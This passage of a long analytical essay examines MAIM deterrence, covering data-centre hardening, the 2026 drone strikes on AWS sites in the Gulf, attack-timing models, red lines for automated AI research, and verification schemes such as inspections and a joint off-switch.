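A government that fears an attack on its AI chips could try to protect them instead of preparing to replace them. It could bury its data centres, defend them from the air, or install enough spare equipment to restore them quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that full protection is impractical at the scale a bid for superintelligence would need. Critics reply that a determined state could manage it and would not have to protect everything.

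### The case against burying a data centre

The proponents write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. A state that wanted real protection would therefore have to build deep underground, which would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the site would be hard because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. It would also be hard to expand the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival would have years to sabotage the site before it opened.

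Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for the construction time or the cost. One of the few public estimates comes from Larry Hall, who sells bunkers through his firm, Survival Condo. He told Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that an underground data centre would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. That suggests a multiplier of up to about two, rather than three to five. But most of Hall's clients want fairly small facilities, and nobody is publicly known to have built a gigawatt-scale AI data centre underground. The proponents' multiplier could be right for a site that large.

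Burying a data centre might also delay its opening by less than it lengthens construction. According to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), developers can usually build the shell of a very large data centre in 18 to 24 months, but waits for grid connections push the total to between four and six years in major markets. If a site has to wait five years for power, a shell that takes six years instead of two delays the opening by only one year. A government that moved the project to the front of the queue for electricity would lose this advantage, because the opening date would then depend on construction.

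Hall puts the price of an underground shell at more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice the cost above ground. If a one-gigawatt campus needs 4 million square feet, its underground shell would cost about $8 billion, or $4 billion more than an ordinary one. The extra $4 billion is 13% of the $30 billion price of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. But Hall's price excludes power and cooling, and cooling a gigawatt underground could easily cost more than the digging.

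The proponents' "several hundreds of billions" is a total, and much of it would go to things the state needs anyway. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) estimates that a 500-megawatt site with its own power supply costs $25 to $30 billion to build and equip. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost $250 to $300 billion, not counting excavation.

This cost is less daunting than it was when the proponents wrote. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion in 2026, and Amazon alone committed $220 billion, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A $300 billion project spread over five years would take $60 billion a year, or about 9% of the $670 billion. The United States could afford to build such a site, although a poorer country would find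 it much harder.

The difficulty of expanding a buried site is a more serious problem. If the record power capacity of a single site kept doubling every ten months, a site designed to match today's record would have about a fifth of the new record if it opened after two years, a twelfth after three and a sixty-fourth after five. Growth that fast is very unlikely to last five years, and planners could dig a larger cavern than they needed at first. Still, each year that burial adds to construction would leave the site further behind above-ground sites.

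### How large a reserve?

Wildeford and Delaney suggested that a sufficiently motivated military project could put its data centres underground or in other places that are hard to strike. They did not estimate the cost. Their argument is much stronger if the state protects only enough compute to carry on after an attack. It could use ordinary data centres in peacetime and move the most important work to the protected ones when it had to.

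A small reserve looks feasible. Data centres already operate in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe, and the proponents accept that smaller underground sites are easier to cool. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers where a state might hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It concludes that underwater sites are possible but uneconomic, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, and that underground sites are much easier to maintain. The paper is about concealment, but a site deep in a mine could also offer protection from missiles. By the earlier estimate, about 32,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months, so a reserve of 100,000 would be more than enough to train one such model.

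Keeping a lead in research takes more. In an earlier example, a developer left with a tenth of its compute did research 6.3 times more slowly. The delay is then

delay = work remaining × (slowdown − 1)

where the work remaining is the time it would have taken without the attack. The table assumes that the same relation between compute and speed holds for smaller losses, that the developer never replaces what it lost, and that its rival is six months behind and suffers no damage.

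| Share of the project's compute that survives | Slowdown | Most work that can remain if the project is to keep its lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 times | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 3.0 times | 3 months |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 8 months |
| 75% | 1.3 times | 23 months |

A reserve with a tenth of the project's compute would save the project only if it was almost finished. A reserve with half would protect a lead through the last eight months, which might cover much of an intelligence recursion.

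These shares are of the compute the project itself was using. A laboratory with a quarter of the country's compute would lose no compute if the government had protected a quarter of the national total and gave the laboratory all of it. But Epoch AI's figures imply that American AI data centres have a capacity of roughly 25 gigawatts, so the reserve would need about six gigawatts. At the price of the 500-megawatt site above, that would cost $300 to $370 billion, again mostly for chips and power that someone would have bought anyway. The critics are right that a state could protect enough compute to finish a model, but protecting a whole research programme would mean building on the scale that the proponents call impractical.

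### Partial protection

Most of the protection companies buy is much more modest. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf states, notes that the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, have spare power, water and internet connections. But it says their physical security is meant mainly to keep out intruders rather than withstand drones. Spare equipment doesn't prevent a strike, but it can shorten the outage that follows. Separate halls also help. If a campus has four halls, each with its own power and cooling, a strike on one may leave three quarters of the chips running.

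Isolating a training network makes it harder to hack, but a missile could still destroy its chips. Designers therefore have to decide which attacks to defend against. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for sites facing the most capable states, sets different physical requirements depending on whether the operator fears only theft or also sabotage.

Simple physical measures are fairly cheap. The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* cites an estimate from Integrated Security Systems that perimeter walls or protection for servers would add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making them sound affordable. On a fixed budget, a 6% increase would leave the developer with about 6% less compute. A two-year project would then finish about five weeks late, by the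 calculation used for the table.

Governments could also defend data centres from the air. Marks argues in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that missiles threaten AI infrastructure no more than they threaten oil refineries and desalination plants, which Gulf states have protected for years. He asks whether governments will include data centres in the same defences or treat them as ordinary commercial property.

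Air defence can be useful even if it doesn't stop every missile. Suppose one hit disables a site. If interceptors stop half of incoming missiles, the attacker needs three missiles for at least an 80% chance of hitting the site. If they stop nine in ten, it needs 16, or 640 to have the same chance at each of 40 sites. A state could hardly present a salvo of 640 missiles as a limited action against one dangerous project. If the proponents are right that nothing stops hypersonic missiles, one would be enough for each site, and air defence would work only against an attacker with too few hypersonic missiles to hit every site.

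### The drone strikes in the Gulf

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, which retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. On 1 March objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, according to an AWS statement quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The outage was therefore partly a safety measure, at least at first.

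AWS soon confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had also caused damage. The company said the strikes had caused structural damage and cut power, and that firefighting had caused water damage (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). The outages affected banks, payments, delivery apps and business software, and the attacks were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres (Fortune, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). AWS said it expected recovery "to be prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

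Recovery took longer than many customers could wait. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. It was still working on two others in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), an AFP report. Haranas quoted the company as saying that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update in the coming months.

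The Bahrain outage is poor evidence of what one drone can do, because the March drones may not have caused all of it. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* described a further disruption in Bahrain after the first strikes. Cruise missiles hit the Bahrain data centre months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed".

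Customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. AWS said most of those affected in the UAE had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Customers lost their data if they kept the only copy in Bahrain or at the UAE site that AWS gave up on. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones in the first days of the war that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions.

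### Would a training run recover as easily?

An AI developer can also back up its work, because a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. A developer that keeps a recent checkpoint in another country would lose very little work if a missile hit the data centre.

A large training run would have more trouble than a bank's payment system finding somewhere to continue. The payment system can run on a small part of another data centre, but the training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and few owners have that many to spare. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce compute is. A government could take the chips from other users, but a private company would probably have to wait or pay a great deal.

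How much the loss of one site delays a project depends on how many others it has. By the calculation used for the table, a project spread evenly over ten sites falls a little over two weeks behind if it loses one of them for six and a half months. If all its chips were at that site and it could find no others, it would lose the full six and a half months, which is just over Delaney's threshold for a sufficient attack.

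AWS was also repairing its sites in conditions that an American or Chinese developer might not face. Iran could strike again at any time, and once most customers had moved, the company had less commercial reason to hurry. A government in a race for superintelligence would presumably work faster. But drones usually carry much smaller warheads than the missiles a great power would use, and in the statements above AWS did not say how many servers it had lost or whether they included AI chips. The strikes show that a few drones can put an ordinary, undefended data centre out of use for more than half a year, but they are much weaker evidence about how long a national AI project would stop.

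### A cheap attack and a long outage

Almost a year before the war, Harris and Harris (2025) made a similar claim about American data centres in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited an AI data centre with former special forces operators. They concluded that a very cheap attack could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. The published version omits the details.

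The estimate of the outage's length comes from one conversation, in which the site's security lead told the authors that getting the data centre back online would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The security lead presumably knew the site well, but a spoken estimate is less reliable than a repair plan. The Gulf outages make it more believable that a data centre could stay closed that long, although their causes may have been quite different.

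The report also gives reasons to expect a shorter outage. One special forces operator thought simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and according to the report, special government powers could considerably reduce the wait for replacement parts. However, many important components already have waiting lists of several years, and China makes many of them. If the Chinese government thought the United States was close to superintelligence, it could delay the shipments.

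Harris and Harris think perfect security is impossible. They want data centres to be secure enough that the United States could tell who was responsible for an attack and credibly threaten retaliation. Partial protection helps because an attacker that can't rely on a cheap, quiet method has to use a larger and more conspicuous one.

They doubt that existing data centres can reach even this standard. Edouard Harris told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that dozens of sites might be impossible to retrofit. The report concludes that the United States might have to start building a fully secure, gigawatt-scale data centre within months. Harris and Harris agree with MAIM's proponents that AI projects are easy to disable and that fixing this would take years, but they want the government to start fixing it.

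### Is hardening worth the cost?

Hendrycks and Khoja objected that hardening is slow, makes a state less competitive and confirms its hostile intentions. The UAE's response to the strikes offers some evidence on these objections. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the country was revising its plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. The plans include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Officials were also considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains, which resembles the critics' idea of a protected reserve.

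The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead with only modest changes. This suggests a state can keep building while it adds protection, but Reuters could not find out how the wider redesign would affect costs or timing. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. The UAE is preparing for attacks from Iran, and protection that is adequate against Iranian drones might be of little use against China or the United States.

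A state that hardens only a reserve may lose little competitiveness, because it can keep using its ordinary data centres during construction and then use the reserve's chips for research until there is an attack. The construction time matters more. A state that started in late 2026 and took three to six years would finish between late 2029 and late 2032, and the reserve would be too late if superintelligence arrived first. Hendrycks and Khoja restrict their argument to the near term, and they need MAIM to hold for only some years. Even if the critics are right that hardening works, it might come too late to undermine MAIM in the period that matters most to its proponents.

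The argument that hardening signals hostile intent has weakened since the strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that even rumours of hardening could alarm a rival, and favoured agreements against it. But any government that watched the war in the Gulf now has an ordinary reason to put walls and air defences around its data centres. A rival would learn little about a country's ambitions from such measures, though a bunker for several gigawatts of AI chips would be much harder to explain.

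A rival that saw a bunker as a sign of a bid for dominance would have a reason to sabotage it before it opened, as the proponents expect. But an unfinished bunker contains few or no chips. The attacker would risk a war to delay the bunker's protection, without slowing the research in the data centres above ground.

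## Uncertain effects, timing and the credibility of the threat

A state that attacks a rival's AI project risks retaliation whether or not the attack works. The delay could range from a few hours, for an interrupted training run, to several years, for a sustained campaign against chips and factories. The attacker has to accept the whole risk without knowing how much delay it will gain. Its rival knows this too, and may decide the threat is a bluff.

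In a very simple model, a state attacks if

d · p · B > R

where

- d is the chance that the rival's project really would lead to dominance;
- p is the chance that the attack delays it for long enough;
- B is what the attacker gains by preventing that dominance;
- R is the expected cost of retaliation.

If B is 100 and R is 30 (illustrative figures), the attack makes sense only if d × p is above 30%. A government that is 60% sure of the danger and 60% sure that its weapons will work gets 36%, so it attacks. If it is only 50% sure of each, it gets 25% and does nothing.

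A state deciding whether to keep racing has to guess both whether its rival will attack and whether the attack will wipe out its lead. In the earlier threshold model, if the other damage was small, the chance of losing the lead had to be about 70% to deter the state. If there is a 70% chance that the rival attacks and a 70% chance that the attack succeeds, the state loses its lead only 49% of the time, so it keeps racing. If the two chances were equal, each would have to be about 84% to deter it.

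Wildeford and Delaney worried that Washington might mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff. Delaney later pointed out that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

### Deterring the attack itself

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threat is that a state can deter maiming attacks the same way it deters any other attack. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises R, or make the attack likely to fail, which lowers p. They read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data centre would probably be even riskier for China. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

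Delaney gives two more reasons why retaliation could be severe. AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on it might look like the start of a larger attack. China also seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear in flight, so Washington might mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

But the American counter-threat also has a credibility problem. A president seems very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a sabotaged training run, particularly if nobody could prove who sabotaged it. A reader who replied to Delaney's review expected the United States to answer low-level sabotage with more sabotage, which would be discreet and would give hawks an alternative to escalation. The reader estimated a 95% chance that China would use low-level sabotage and a 20% chance that it would go as far as direct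 strikes.

If that is roughly right, the attacks a rival would readily carry out would mostly delay a developer by days or weeks. Fear of retaliation is most likely to deter the attacks that could delay it by years.

High stakes could change this. Delaney thinks China would take very large risks to preserve its sovereignty. If B is 1,000 instead of 100, a state that is 60% sure the danger is real and 60% sure its weapons will work attacks unless it expects the harm from retaliation to exceed 360. The belief that world domination is at stake therefore makes attacks on the racer harder to deter, just as the threshold model showed it does for racing.

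### Attack early or wait?

Waiting gives a government better evidence that a rival's project is dangerous, but it leaves less of the project to delay. In the strike model, attacks on chip production cause the longest delays when they come early. At that stage the attacker would be bombing an ordinary industry, perhaps years before anyone had built a dangerous AI.

A late attack would be easier to justify. But if the project needs only one more month, destroying 90% of its compute delays it by about five months (by the earlier formula for a developer that never replaces its chips), slightly less than a six-month lead. The attack might also be impossible by then. Mazarr argued that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could block the attack, giving it something like a veto over its rival's strategy.

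The table puts made-up numbers on the dilemma.

| Time left before superintelligence | Chance that the danger is real (d) | Chance that the delay is long enough (p) | Both (d × p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% | 38% |
| 6 months | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 month | 95% | 15% | 14% |

If the harm from retaliation is 30% of the benefit, attacking makes sense at 18 months and six months, but not at three years or one month. If it is 45%, attacking never makes sense, and a rival that knew this could race without much fear of sabotage.

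A real government would also have trouble telling which row applied to it. The reader who put numbers on China's choices noted that even the developer can't know how far it is from a recursion, or how quickly the recursion would produce superintelligence. A rival that thinks it has 18 months may therefore have only one month.

### Telling a bid for dominance from ordinary progress

Jason Ross Arnold's argument in AI Frontiers is mainly about this lack of information. A government could see a threat that doesn't exist. In his example, American analysts notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project and the two countries start to escalate. A government could also miss a real threat, such as a powerful new model architecture that American spies fail to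 detect.

Arnold's real example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than frontier American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold concludes that governments should track compute, chips and data centres, and also new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, which are much harder to see from a satellite.

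R1 did not give China a lead, so it is only a mild example of what Arnold fears. It may also understate the difficulty, because DeepSeek released the model openly, which a laboratory trying to hide a recursion would not do.

False alarms could be common even if monitoring is good. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Its adversary's spies would detect a real one 90% of the time, but would also raise the alarm 5% of the time when there was none. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

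(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

If the attack has a 60% chance of causing a long enough delay, d × p is only 16%, about half of what the attacker needs in the opening example. A second, independent alarm would raise d from 27% to 87%. But warning signs often have a common cause. A company that opens a large cloud service buys more chips and uses more electricity, so an analyst who sees both signs learns little more than from seeing one. The rival might also spread false information. Arnold expects states to understate their progress, possibly with the help of AI.

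Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task, because American laboratories are poorly secured and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. The United States may therefore have worse information than China. It has less reason to attack while it leads, but if China ever appears to pull ahead, this worse information makes a mistaken American attack more likely.

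### A hair-trigger balance

In a 2025 essay, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each state would watch the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity and neither would know when the critical moment had come. Arnold describes how this could spiral. A state that looks close to superintelligence expects an attack, so it considers attacking first. Its rival can anticipate this, and so has a motive to attack even sooner.

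The comparison with a nuclear hair-trigger is a little misleading, though. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons the enemy would use to retaliate, but a strike on data centres would leave the enemy's missiles and most of its hackers intact. A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article made this point, arguing that sabotaging a rival's AI project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. Striking first would therefore offer much less protection than Arnold assumes in describing the spiral, unless the rival's attack depended on the AI in those data centres.

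Each government still faces pressure to act early because it fears that the other will finish first. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers two motives for such an attack: securing the advantages of AGI for oneself and denying them to a rival. Kreps, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), sees the main risk of miscalculation in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

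Crisis exercises offer some evidence about how people would behave. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser about a scenario called Two Moonshots. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the hair-trigger argument, although participants faced no real consequences for their advice and the exercises tested only the American side. RAND has also run a game called Breakwater about instability in the US-Chinese AI rivalry, and RAND's *Abby Doll — Publications* lists a 2026 report with an overview and initial observations.

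### Could a recursion outrun the response?

Abecassis argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

The time needed depends on how quickly governments act. Suppose a rival needs four weeks to notice the recursion, four to confirm it, and four more to decide and attack. The attack then destroys 90% of the project's compute, which makes the remaining research 6.3 times slower.

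| Length of the recursion without an attack | Work left when the attack comes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | none | none |
| 15 weeks | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 14 weeks | 74 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 40 weeks | 212 weeks |

Under these assumptions, the recursion must last at least 17 weeks for the attack to cause a six-month delay, so Abecassis is right if it takes six weeks, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right if it takes a year. But the attack assumed here is extremely violent. A cyberattack that delayed the developer by five weeks would not eliminate a six-month lead, however early it came.

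The rival may have less time than the total suggests, because an accelerating recursion looks fairly ordinary at first. In an earlier example, software efficiency doubled four times in about 15 months, and the last doubling took two months. A rival that waited for the third doubling before raising the alarm would have only those two months left, less than the 12 weeks it needs.

The proponents also need a recursion to be fast enough to turn a small lead into dominance, but slow enough for spies, officials and generals to react. As evidence of the danger, they quote Altman's remark about a decade of research in a year, but he goes on to mention doing it in a month. Delaney acknowledges the tension. If progress is too fast, China may not see it coming, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks takeoff over months to years would probably give China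 time to respond. That range is plausible, but MAIM depends on it being right.

If this turns out to be wrong, Hendrycks and Khoja would move the red line earlier to leave a wider safety margin. A state would then have to give up more to avoid crossing it.

### Where the line falls when automation is gradual

A recursion means *fully* autonomous AI research, but a laboratory can automate its work gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if the United States advances in small steps, no single step obviously justifies an attack. They call this the salami-slicing problem.

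Small steps in automation can still produce large jumps in speed. Imagine that AIs do their share of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at the usual pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − share done by AI)

If AIs do a quarter of the work, research is 1.3 times as fast. It is twice as fast if they do half, ten times as fast if they do 90%, and a hundred times as fast if they do 99%. The real gains would be smaller, since experiments take time and need chips, but the last few tasks that people do would probably still limit the overall speed.

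A red line at full autonomy could come too late. A laboratory where AIs did 95% of the work would be 20 times faster, and could do a decade's research in six months, without crossing the line. A line at 50% would catch the laboratory much earlier, but a rival would then have to threaten war over a doubling of the laboratory's usual speed, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of good management.

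A rival could look at other signs, such as whether AIs choose their own experiments, how many copies are doing research, and whether the AIs are building their successor. Some of these would be nearly impossible to see from outside. For example, research is arguably not fully autonomous if an engineer approves the AIs' plans every evening, but a company could end that practice with one email.

Mazarr is less worried about gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, over a longer period than some people suggest, and at different times in different fields. No single moment would then offer a chance of total dominance, so a rival would have less reason to attack and no obvious time to do it. He adds that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no fear that a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. His argument is weaker if the speed of research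 depends on the last few tasks that humans still do, because automating those tasks could sharply accelerate progress that had been gradual for years. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change how both governments see the race.

### Can a vague red line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Laws that use vague words like "reasonable" also constrain people's behaviour. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO never would.

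These examples show that a precise line isn't always needed. But the American cyber threat also supports Wildeford and Delaney's argument that states can deter maiming attacks. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation keeps rivals from attacking the power grid, it might also keep China from launching a major cyberattack on American data centres. A vague line also works best when the other side knows roughly what it forbids, as a Russian pilot near the border does. A laboratory may not know how close it is to a recursion.

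Hendrycks and Khoja also think that mild early sabotage would convey a warning even if all other communication had failed. Delaney agrees that escalating step by step could show that China was serious.

Sabotage may delay a project even if the victim can't tell who did it, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but it works as a warning only if the victim knows who was responsible. A developer that thinks its training run failed by accident learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. The attacker could privately admit responsibility, but that would give its rival grounds to retaliate. An acknowledged cyberattack might show that the attacker objects to the project, but it would be little evidence that the attacker would launch missiles and risk a war, because states already treat cyberattacks as normal.

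On visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept Arnold's argument but deny that it counts against MAIM in particular, because states that can't see each other's progress would be nervous in any race to superintelligence. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't address the narrower objection that a state can't reliably threaten to stop a recursion it can't see.

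Better monitoring might help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to learn to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, partly so that they don't attack data centres that merely serve consumers. Arnold doubts that either government would make the distinction both accurately and in time.

### How likely is it to work?

Delaney is the only critic who has estimated the probability of the whole chain of events. He assigns 70% to China fearing disempowerment, 60% to an attack and 60% to an American retreat. These multiply to about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months.

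His first two premises alone, though, imply a 42% chance of a six-month delay, because the second already requires one. The 25% figure is the lower chance that the attacks cause that delay and Washington also gives way.

Correlation between the premises could also affect the result, but only if each of the three figures was estimated without assuming the other premises. Delaney calls the premises largely independent, but he states the second and third on the condition that the earlier ones hold. If readers take that condition literally, the figures already account for any correlation, and multiplying them is correct.

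Suppose there is an even chance that leaders in both countries take superintelligence seriously. If they do, the three premises have a 95%, 90% and 85% chance of being true. If they don't, the chances fall to 45%, 30% and 35%. The averages are still 70%, 60% and 60%, but the chance that all three hold is now 39%.

The correlation could also go the other way. American leaders who take superintelligence seriously might be less willing to give it up. If the chance that they back down is 30% when they take it seriously and 90% when they don't, the averages stay the same but the overall chance falls to 19%.

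The reader who expected low-level sabotage gave figures of 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% overall, and thought the premises were highly correlated. For extreme attacks, the reader's figures multiply to about 13%, although the reader wrote 17%. The 60% is not directly comparable with Delaney's 25%, because the reader's 95% is the chance that China tries low-level sabotage at all, while Delaney counts only attacks that delay the United States by six months. The reader's third figure includes doubts about whether sabotage would slow the United States much. The reader expected sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most.

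Another reader thought 70% was much too high for the first premise but did not suggest another figure. The reader argued that the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party would find the idea of losing power to an AI too outlandish to risk a war over, and that Chinese technology executives could always assure them that the country was only a little behind. Lowering the figure to 35% would halve Delaney's result, to about 13%.

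## Proposals to keep AI projects vulnerable, and the alternatives

Many of the technical objections to MAIM assume that governments will bury data centres, scatter chips and hide research. MAIM's proponents answer that governments could agree not to. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid drastic hardening and to accept transparency and verification. They think this would turn unplanned sabotage into a more stable form of deterrence.

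*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* contains a useful test for such arrangements. It defines a country's breakout time as the time it would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals can stop it only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

and if their sabotage then works. States could make the standoff more stable by watching each other more closely, by staying easy to sabotage, or by lengthening the breakout.

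### Four ways to stay vulnerable

| Measure | Objection it meets | What states would have to do | How a rival could detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to harden | Hardening | Leave data centres above ground and lightly defended | Satellite images of digging or air defences |
| Few, large, remote sites | Dispersal | Gather their chips in declared places away from cities | Chip sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers |
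| Inspection | Uncertainty about the rival's progress | Admit foreigners to sites full of commercial and military secrets | Refused visits, or chip use that doesn't match what the owner declared |
| Joint off-switch | Uncertainty about whether an attack would work | Give a rival or a shared authority the means to shut down their chips | Surprise tests, and searches for chips that the switch doesn't control |

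None of these measures stops a country from rebuilding. To prevent that, states would have to limit the supply of chips or dismantle what they have, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty led countries to scrap warships. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure.

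The MIRI agenda suggests banning data centres in bunkers or submarines. This would be the easiest of these rules to monitor, because a rival could watch the digging for years. Computer security is much harder to see from outside. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that would protect AI models from the most capable states, partly with devices that let data flow in only one direction. These sites would run finished models rather than train new ones, but running models would be much of the work in an intelligence recursion. RAND thinks developers could build them today with proven technology.

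A treaty could permit such security and still ban bunkers, but this would block the mildest forms of sabotage and leave the most violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert tampering, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

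Gathering chips at fewer sites helps an attacker mainly because it can aim more weapons at each one. Suppose the attacker has 40 weapons, each with an independent 80% chance of disabling its target. If the chips are spread equally across 40 sites and the project needs six of them to continue, firing one weapon at each site stops the project 16% of the time. If the same chips are at five sites, the attacker can aim eight weapons at each, and the chance that any site survives is about 1 in 80,000.

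Putting the sites far from cities would reduce civilian deaths, and so probably the retaliation. In the earlier example of an attacker choosing its moment, cutting the expected harm from 45% of the benefit to 30% made an attack worthwhile at two of the four dates. Remote siting could have the same effect, but by lowering the expected harm it would also make a mistaken attack more likely.

Hidden chips are the obvious way to cheat. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring rather than their share of the total. If inspectors found 99% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, about 150,000 would still be missing. At the rate assumed earlier, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks.

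Inspection would do most to reduce false alarms. In an earlier example, only 27% of spies' alarms about a recursion were genuine, because the spies raised false alarms 5% of the time. If inspectors cut that rate to 0.5%, 79% would be genuine. Inspection could also shorten the time a government needs to notice and confirm a recursion. If that time fell from eight weeks to two, the government could impose a six-month delay on a recursion as short as 11 weeks, rather than 17.

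Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools for verification don't exist yet, but physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. States have usually been reluctant to grant it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and protecting trade secrets. States would find such inspections easier to accept, but they would miss a 30-megawatt site, which may be large enough to train a frontier model.

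A joint off-switch would let states halt AI projects by command instead of by missile strike. In the MIRI agenda, "Off Switch" refers to the technical, legal and institutional means by which a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, could halt dangerous AI everywhere. The agenda also includes the question of what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be for two rivals in a standoff.

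Shutting down chips without damaging them is reversible, so it should provoke less retaliation than a strike. But that would also make a shutdown switch tempting to use on poor evidence. Suppose preventing a rival's dominance has a value of 100, the switch works 95% of the time, and retaliation does 10 units of harm. A government would then act on an alarm with only a 27% chance of being genuine, because the expected benefit of about 26 exceeds the harm. Requiring both countries' consent would prevent this, but it would also let a country that was cheating block the shutdown. A shared authority might avoid both problems, if each country trusted it with the power to shut down a large part of its economy.

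### The comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

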